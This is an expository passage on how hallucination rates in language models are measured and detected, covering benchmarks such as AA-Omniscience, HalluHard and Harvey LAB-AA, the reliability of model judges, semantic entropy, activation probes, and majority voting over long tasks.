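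Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index when the test came out, and only three models scored above zero. It left about as large a share of questions unanswered as Carbon did, but Carbon made far fewer errors, so the improvement can't come just from abstaining more often. Carbon must have been able to answer more of the questions correctly, been better at choosing which ones to leave unanswered, or both. The two models answered different versions of the test, but the later version was harder for most models, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

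A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows many of the answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, at 4%. But its index was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and gave no full answer to about half or more. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed an even lower rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters. A model that small can't have stored many of these facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

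The rate can also make a very knowledgeable model look bad. A model that gets 95% of questions right, 4% wrong and leaves 1% unanswered has a hallucination rate of 80%. A model that gets 10% right, 9% wrong and leaves 81% unanswered has a rate of 10%, although it makes more than twice as many errors.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so a hospital and a law firm would have had reason to choose different models.

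A common worry about such tests is that developers may train on the questions. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 questions at launch and kept the rest private. Models that had memorised the public questions should score higher on them, but Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, public and private scores in v1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that training on the public questions hasn't distorted the ranking so far.

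### Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers usually score a longer answer by splitting it into atomic claims and checking each one. Suppose the doctor's memo says, "A 2019 trial in 140 patients found that drug A halved relapses." That sentence contains at least three claims, about the date, the number of patients and the result. *FActScore*, an early benchmark of this kind from 2023, measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source supports.

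The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which came out in 2024 with a set of questions called LongFact, automates the checking with a language model and a search engine. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write another query. After five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE judges claims using only the short snippets that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues give an example from particle physics, in which an answer cited a review article for a claim about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare decay. The article does discuss this, but SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the article only in general terms. SAFE can also make the opposite mistake, when a vague snippet seems to confirm a claim that the full page doesn't.

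These benchmarks have become too easy for strong models. OpenAI tested seven of its models, including GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5, without web browsing. Their hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore. With browsing, all five models it tested had rates below 6% on both benchmarks. Such low rates are weak evidence of how often a model would hallucinate about a rare disease, because most LongFact questions are about topics that many web pages cover.

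Another weakness of precision is that a model can improve its score by saying less. An answer with one safe claim gets 100%, while a full and useful answer with one mistake in twenty claims gets 95%. Researchers often also report recall, the share of the relevant information that an answer includes.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, concentrates on obscure material. It starts from 950 questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the rest from papers with more than 1,000. All the papers and guidelines date from before 2024, so the models had a chance to learn about them.

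Each question begins a three-turn conversation in which another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question about each of the first two answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the questions in each of the three subjects that need citations, and judged up to five claims from each answer.

The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, handles these claims as follows:

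1. It extracts claims that have both a cited source and a statement about what the source says.
2. It searches for the source, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads web pages and PDFs and picks out the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the statement. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web freely.

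A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. Under the instructions for legal claims, a reference fails if its page number is wrong, and a statement fails if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. The judge checks only claims that have citations, so false statements without one are not counted. It would also pass the outdated 20 mg dose in the doctor's memo if the memo cited the old edition of the guideline.

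For programming, the judge looks at the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if it contains a package that can't be installed, an import that doesn't exist, or an invented function or argument. For example, `pandas.read_jsonl` sounds plausible, but the pandas library has no such function.

### What HalluHard found

These are the hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025, with and without web search:

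| | GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Smaller and older models did worse. Without search, the smallest GPT-5 model averaged 85.1%, the middle one 75.9% and the largest 71.8%. Newer models may well do better.

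The averages combine programming scores, which count responses, with other scores, which count claims. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, 29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in programming, are therefore not directly comparable. If each medical answer made five claims, and each claim had an independent 29.2% chance of being hallucinated, 82% of answers would contain at least one hallucination. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but it would still be far above 29%.

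GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose slightly when it could search, and so did Claude's on programming. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but search clearly didn't bring the large improvement in these two cases that it brought elsewhere.

Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong on research questions. Subtracting that from the total leaves the claims with a real reference that doesn't support them:

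| Research questions | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it reduced the share of claims with a real but unsupportive source by only one percentage point. In the doctor's memo, search would probably have prevented the invented trial but might have left the invented blood-test interval, which is harder to catch.

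Claude did better on content, perhaps partly because it chose easier sources. It cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

On legal, research and medical questions, the hallucination rate rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, as in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 20% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. The share was below 10% for most models, which seems too small to explain much of the rise. Another possible explanation is that follow-up questions tend to ask for more detail, and models get details wrong most often. Asking the same follow-up questions after a corrected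 first answer would help to separate these explanations, but nobody tested this.

Programming showed the opposite pattern. Programming conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer opportunities to invent things.

Thinking helped some models and not others. On legal questions, the researchers varied how much effort the models put into reasoning:

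| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| | High | 25.7% | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 |
| | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 |
| | High | 44.8% | 1,454 |

A little thinking changed GPT-5.2's hallucination rate a lot, but more thinking had no consistent effect. Claude's rate was only slightly lower at high effort than at low effort, but its answers were longer, so the number of hallucinated claims in its judged answers rose from about 550 to about 650. DeepSeek's thinking and non-thinking models had nearly the same average rate across all subjects, 76.8% and 75.8%.

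In the programming results, most models hallucinated least in Python, which has by far the most public code of the four languages. DeepSeek's non-thinking model hallucinated in 49% of its Python responses and 83% of its responses in Elixir, a much less common language. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 20% and 23%, so the stronger model seems to have been less affected by the scarcity of Elixir training data.

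The earlier finding that models err more on obscure items than on invented ones comes from a separate set of 350 short questions. Some were about paintings by little-known artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording for paintings and papers the researchers had invented, such as an artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Models abstained much more on these short questions than in long answers, which suggests that a model that does well on short questions won't necessarily do well on a memo.

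The results on these questions only partly matched Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that thinking makes models less likely to abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking than without it, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less.

### Can a model judge be trusted?

All of HalluHard's rates depend on a model's verdicts. To check them, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours reading papers and judging the claims in ten answers to research questions, a little over 120 claims in all. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic judges with the verdicts that the students settled on together:

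| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Agreement between HalluHard's judge and people is fairly close to agreement between people. The judge costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model. Its lead over that model on content is only three or four claims, so a larger sample might reverse it. On legal questions, a person who reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content.

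The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It wrongly rejected one reference because the article ran to page 645 and the citation stopped at page 644. It also accepted a claim that the opinion in a case about the trademark "Fish-Fri" set out a general rule about puns, but the human reviewer found no such rule there. The two students disagreed for similar reasons, since one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms and the other accepted a paraphrase.

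The effect on the scores can be larger than "88% agreement" suggests. Suppose that a judge gets a share e of its verdicts wrong, whether the claim is sound or hallucinated. If the true hallucination rate is h, the measured rate is

h × (1 − e) + (1 − h) × e

With e = 12%, a model that never hallucinated would still score 12%. A true rate of 20% would appear as about 27%, and one of 80% as about 73%. A judge like this is accurate enough to show that search halved Claude's hallucination rate, but it would be poor at distinguishing a model that hallucinates 1% of the time from one that does so 3% of the time. Differences of that size will matter as models improve.

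HalluHard's real judge may make one kind of error more often than the other, so this formula can't correct the published rates. To correct them, researchers would have to measure the two kinds of error separately, ideally for each model, since some models' style may be easier for a judge to check.

### Finished pieces of work

A hallucination rate per claim doesn't show whether a document is safe to use. One wrong deadline can ruin a legal memo in which every other claim is correct, while a misspelled name may not matter.

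Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, scores the whole document an agent writes. Its 120 private tasks cover 24 areas of law. In each task, the agent reads a set of case documents and writes something a lawyer might need, such as a memo or a summary of a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial). In the first version, a single model judge compared the result with a list of criteria. The judge can miss an invented fact this way, because the list covers what the document should contain and can't include every fact an agent might invent.

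Version 1.1 adds a check for this. Three model judges now do the grading. According to Artificial Analysis, they compare every document with the case files and give no credit to one that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the criteria.

This scoring rule is much closer to how a client would judge the work, and it is harsh on long documents. If a memo makes 50 important claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being hallucinated, about 40% of such memos will score zero. An agent would have to reduce the chance to about 0.2% per claim for 90% of its memos to pass.

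It also makes the judges' errors matter more. When a judge wrongly flags one claim in HalluHard, the model's score drops by a fraction of a percentage point, but here the model can fail the whole task. A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges each erred independently 12% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong about 4% of the time. Three judges who all misread a contract clause in the same way would do no better than one. Someone also has to decide which hallucinations are "material", and two lawyers could easily disagree about whether a wrong middle initial on a disclosure form counts.

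### The same question every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, whereas most benchmarks test a model at a single point in time. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand, and the resulting report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), judged them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

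Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or treated a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout the country. One chatbot occasionally failed to give a coherent answer.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, identifies the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes some of their errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right year,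 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

Another error was in reasoning, whereas the answers about the payment and the prime minister were outdated. Asked on 4 August how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its answer still included the people who arrived on 1 August. HalluHard's definition would exclude all these errors, even though people ask chatbots this kind of question.

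If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in three, a test that asks once will usually record it as right, but repeating the question can reveal the inconsistency. Five chatbots answering the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers, which is plenty for measuring consistency. The study can't give a general error rate, though, because it uses only 22 questions, all about British life. It also doesn't show whether an answer changed because the software picked different tokens, found different web pages or received an update.

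In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were already spreading online, and found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models wrongly said, for example, that an AI-generated picture of a window on a Ryanair flight was real. Questions like these are meant to be hard, so the total is a poor guide to how often chatbots make such errors in ordinary use. Some chatbots later corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so the charity's work was changing the answers it was trying to measure.

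### Why scores are hard to compare

The GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without web search, and GPT-5 with thinking has a rate of 65% on HalluHard. Both figures can be correct because LongFact's questions cover well-documented subjects and a claim counts as correct if a search supports it, whereas HalluHard's questions cover obscure details and each detail requires a precise citation. A hallucination rate depends on the questions and the way of counting, so GPT-5 has no single general rate.

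The grading criteria can affect a reported failure rate as much as the questions do. In a study by the company Forum AI, four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Quoting the 90% as a hallucination rate therefore overstates it by a factor of at least two. Forum AI's own model did the grading, so the smaller figure also depends on how accurately that model grades. The study also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

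Comparing scores from different versions of the same test can be just as misleading. Benchmark makers have to replace questions once most models get them right. Vectara, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate, introduced a new dataset after the leading models bunched together at the top of its old ranking. AA-Omniscience v1.1 dropped its saturated questions, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Claude Fable 5.1's score still rose, from 43 in September to 46 in November, so no fixed adjustment can convert scores from one version to the other. GPT-6 Astra's 44, the top score on the original version in September, can't be compared with Carbon's 54 on v1.1.

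Removing easy questions also raises the share of faulty ones, because the questions that nearly every model answers "correctly" are the least likely to have a wrong answer in the key. A language model wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions from source material. The design was meant to make them precise and unambiguous, but a set of 6,000 is likely to contain some mistakes.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models get better. Suppose that 3% of the answers in the AA-Omniscience key were wrong, the same share as the estimate for SimpleQA. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a full answer to about 63% of the questions. If it had answered correctly wherever the key was wrong, about 2% of all its replies would have been correct but marked wrong. Since 5% of its replies were marked wrong in total, two-fifths of its apparent hallucinations would be errors in the test. The same fault would have made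 little difference to the result for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had 31% marked wrong.

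## Detecting errors without an answer key

Software can grade a model's benchmark answers against an answer key, but the doctor's memo has none, so software has to look for other signs that a claim is wrong, preferably before the model bases other claims on it.

### Asking the same question again

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one man's birthday, anyone could tell, without knowing the right date, that at least two were wrong. Disagreement is harder to spot in full sentences, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris."

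*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gets round this by comparing meanings. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The software takes the share p of answers in each group and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

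Suppose the doctor's model has to say how often patients on drug A need a blood test. Six answers say every two weeks, three say every month and one says every three months. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

If all ten answers agreed it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer can pick a threshold above which the system abstains or looks the matter up. (The full method weights each answer by its probability. Simply counting answers, as here, worked about as well and doesn't need access to the probabilities.)

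The grouping sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, so a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. Entropy computed from the exact wording had an average AUROC of 0.691. The comparison used models from 2023 and one-sentence answers, so these figures may not hold for current models or longer answers.

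The method also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write ten extra answers to each question and another model has to compare them. To check a longer text, the software splits it into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and collects three new answers to every question. A memo with 50 claims would need at least 150 extra answers. In a test on 150 claims from short biographies written by GPT-4, this version did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

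Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as the outdated 20 mg dose in the memo. "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" acknowledges this limit and says the method is designed only for answers that vary arbitrarily.

### Signals from the model itself

Using token probabilities takes less computation, because the model already calculates them. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model completing "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". If it gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy is again 0.90. These three words mean different things, but a model that split its probability between "raise" and "increase" would also look uncertain, even though both words describe the same policy.

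One can also ask the model how confident it is, even when the developer keeps the probabilities private. Pesaranghader and Li report that models can often predict better than chance whether they were right. The semantic entropy experiments tested a related method, in which the model was shown its answer with several alternatives and the researchers measured the probability it gave to "True". This method scored 0.698, barely better than entropy computed from the exact wording.

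Pesaranghader and Li suggest that measuring calibration error can expose answers that are confidently wrong. It can show that a model is overconfident in general, but calculating it requires a set of questions with known answers. It also produces only one number for the whole set, so a doctor can't use it to decide which line of a memo to doubt.

A third source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations in long answers (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*).

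They had open models write thousands of detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation and label it as supported or not. For each token, the probe takes the activations h near the end of the model's computation and estimates the probability that the token belongs to something invented:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens. Scoring adds almost no computation to generating the text, so software could flag a citation while the model is still writing it.

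The probes were evaluated by AUROC on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The stronger probe also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

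These are good scores, but a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms. On long answers, when Obeso and colleagues set the stronger probe to flag 10% of the genuine items, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. Suppose a memo contains 50 names, dates and citations, of which 5 are invented. The probe would flag three or four of the invented items and four or five genuine ones. That list would be useful to a careful reader, but software that automatically deleted every flagged item would remove more genuine items than invented ones.

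The researchers made Llama abstain as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated roughly half of the correct answers, so Yona and colleagues' "utility tax" applies to this detector too.

The labels also limit what the probes can learn. Claude's verdicts matched a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test on passages with planted mistakes, Claude found 81% of the mistakes but also rejected 16% of the unchanged items. A false statement can also refer only to real things. In the doctor's memo, the guideline and the blood test it recommends are real, but the testing interval is invented.

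### Whether probes work on new subjects

The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH, and MATH solutions contain few names to invent, so those scores suggest that the probes respond to more than invented names. Probes trained on one model also worked nearly as well on text from another. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. This is a drawback because short answers take much less work to label.

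Other researchers have found worse transfer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on neurons associated with hallucination in six subject areas, including law and finance, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers did consistently worse outside the area they were trained on. In the semantic entropy experiments, a classifier based on the model's activations also did worse on unfamiliar question sets.

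The difference may lie in the training data. Obeso and colleagues used around 25,000 answers on a wide range of subjects, whereas a classifier trained only on finance may learn to recognise only doubtful financial answers. However, they used automatic labels for both training and testing, so a probe that had learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes would appear more accurate than it is.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends training a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with very simple classifiers. It also recommends that detectors identify the incorrect part of an answer, as Obeso and colleagues' probes do.

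*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether a probe can be used to repair errors as well as find them. It pushed the activations of seven models in the direction that the probe associated with correct answers, but this did not correct hallucinations in any of them. Earlier experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names successfully used a similar method to change whether a model answered, which is simpler than correcting its answer. A probe may detect that an answer is wrong even if the activations it reads don't contain the right answer. The paper also does not rule out that its way of changing the activations was badly tuned.

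### Tests that flatter detectors

To score a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have judged this with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) argues that this has made detectors look much better than they are.

ROUGE penalises long answers. If the reference answer is "1998" and the model writes a correct paragraph about the launch, the paragraph shares few words with the reference and counts as a hallucination. In the study, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold, whether or not they were true. A detector that only flags long answers will therefore often match ROUGE's labels.

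The researchers relabelled the answers with a model judge, GPT-4o mini, whose labels matched human judgments much better than ROUGE's did. One detector flags answers containing words to which the model assigned low probability. On one set of questions, its AUROC for Mistral 7B fell from 0.852 to 0.584 with the new labels. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but that divides the difference by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because a score of 0.5 is chance and the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

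Averaged over three question sets, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.751 to 0.760. A detector that measures only the average length of several answers came close to semantic entropy when the prompt included five example answers. It scored 0.713 against semantic entropy's 0.732 for Mistral, and 0.721 against 0.773 for Llama.

Length does carry some information about errors, since the wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. Perhaps a model that doesn't know the answer writes more to avoid answering directly. But the judge also counted refusals as hallucinations, so these scores don't measure hallucination alone.

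Testing on artificial errors can also make detectors look better than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors that compare answers with source documents. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. All five detectors scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, an older benchmark with artificial errors, and one reached 0.996. None reached 0.7 on benchmarks of errors that models had made while answering normally. On one of these benchmarks, scores were also 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the documents were longer than 5,000 characters, which is only two or three pages.

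### Voting on every step

In a long task, a system can use agreement to choose an answer as well as to raise an alarm. It attempts each step several times and continues from the most common result. Suppose each attempt is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

The compounding formula then gives the chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake:

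| Votes per step | Each step right | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 65% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 87% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

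The researchers gave every move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Instead of fixing the number of votes, their software kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same rival. If each vote is right with probability p, the right answer then wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right with probability p = 90% and the winning answer must lead by three votes, a step comes out right 99.86% of the time, and all 50 steps of a task come out right 93% of the time. Each step takes an average of 3.7 votes, because voting stops after three if they all agree and continues only if they disagree.

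GPT-4.1 mini was far better than 90% on single moves. If it erred once in a thousand moves, which is the order of magnitude that Meyerson and colleagues report for its shorter replies, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Chance that one move is wrong | All 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

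With a required lead of three votes, the system solved the puzzle without an error. The result is impressive partly because the model was modest. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

The puzzle suited voting unusually well, though. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model had no long record of earlier errors to imitate. Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so software could count votes by exact match.

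Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both. At one error per thousand, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so this result rules out heavy overlap but not slight overlap. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected, mostly when the software accepted very long or badly formatted replies. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

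The software therefore threw such replies away and asked again, without checking whether the move was right. This barely lowered the average error rate, since long replies were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which several votes failed together. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi; they chose the puzzle to study reliability over many steps. The doctor's memo has few of the puzzle's advantages. Nobody can put a correct strategy for a rare disease into the prompt, and two sound paragraphs about treatment will never match word for word. Semantic entropy could compare their meanings instead, but errors shared by several votes would remain a problem.

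### Votes that share a mistake

In the earlier 50-step task, the model gets each step right 90% of the time on a single attempt. If half of its errors come from steps on which it always gives the same wrong answer, voting cannot raise accuracy per step above 95%, so at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of runs will succeed. If all errors were independent, 24% of runs would succeed with three votes per step.

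Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors of this kind by asking a model the same question 15 more times and keeping the wrong answers that never changed in meaning. They then tested how well several detectors could tell these errors from right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
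|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy collapsed partly because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The drop for the probe is more informative, since the selection did not guarantee it. To some extent, a wrong answer that the model has learned thoroughly seems to resemble a right one even in the model's internal states.

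In model families of up to 72 billion parameters, these errors were also no rarer in larger models, while errors that vary were much less common. If that holds for current models, voting will fail to remove a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model can help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on a second model improved detection in all the main comparisons. However, the best second model was generally a larger one from another family, so much of the benefit may come from its greater knowledge. For one set of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, a probe on only the 70-billion-parameter model's activations scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the smaller model's own activations.

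*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives less encouraging evidence about mixing models. It compares 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

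Tan and colleagues measured how often a second model repeats the first one's error, which a stronger model often avoids by answering correctly. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong, and a multiple-choice question may contain one especially plausible wrong option that both choose. A second model is therefore most useful when it can answer the question correctly. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right if neither can answer the question reliably.

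Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with similar designs or sizes. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. A plausible cause is that models learn from much of the same web text, so a popular misconception will end up in every developer's training data, but neither study tested this explanation.

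*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, though the answer key may have been at fault.

### Graders, programs and proofs

Instead of counting votes, a system can test a step directly. The available checkers differ in what they can test and what they let through:

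| Checker | What it tests | An error it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Trained step grader | Whether a step resembles steps that were marked correct | A falsehood that the grader has learned too |
| Code execution | Whether a program runs and gives the expected results | A correct calculation with the wrong dose |
| Proof checker | Whether every line follows from earlier ones by formal rules | A proof of something other than the intended claim |

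A step grader is a model trained on worked solutions in which people or software have marked each step as right or wrong. It can therefore catch errors that checking the final answer would miss, such as the wrong steps in the multiplications where GPT-3 still reached the right product.

Suppose a grader rejects 80% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones, and the system tries again after each rejection. If 90% of attempts are right, the accepted steps will be right 97.7% of the time:

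(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 97.7%

That is slightly better than a majority vote of three, and it takes an average of 1.14 attempts per step, plus grading. The calculation assumes that a wrong step the grader accepts is no more likely than any other to recur. A grader trained on the same web data as the model may well accept the model's misconceptions, in which case retrying will eventually produce one that passes.

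Running code avoids this weakness, since the result doesn't depend on what anybody has written about the code. If a program calls the nonexistent function `pandas.read_jsonl`, Python stops with an error message, but only when it reaches that line. If the call sits in a part of the program that runs only when a file is damaged, a test with an undamaged file will pass. A program can also run without an error message and still do the wrong thing, such as calculating an order from the outdated dose of drug A.

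A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a program to check every inference. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the proof looks or how many models agree with it.

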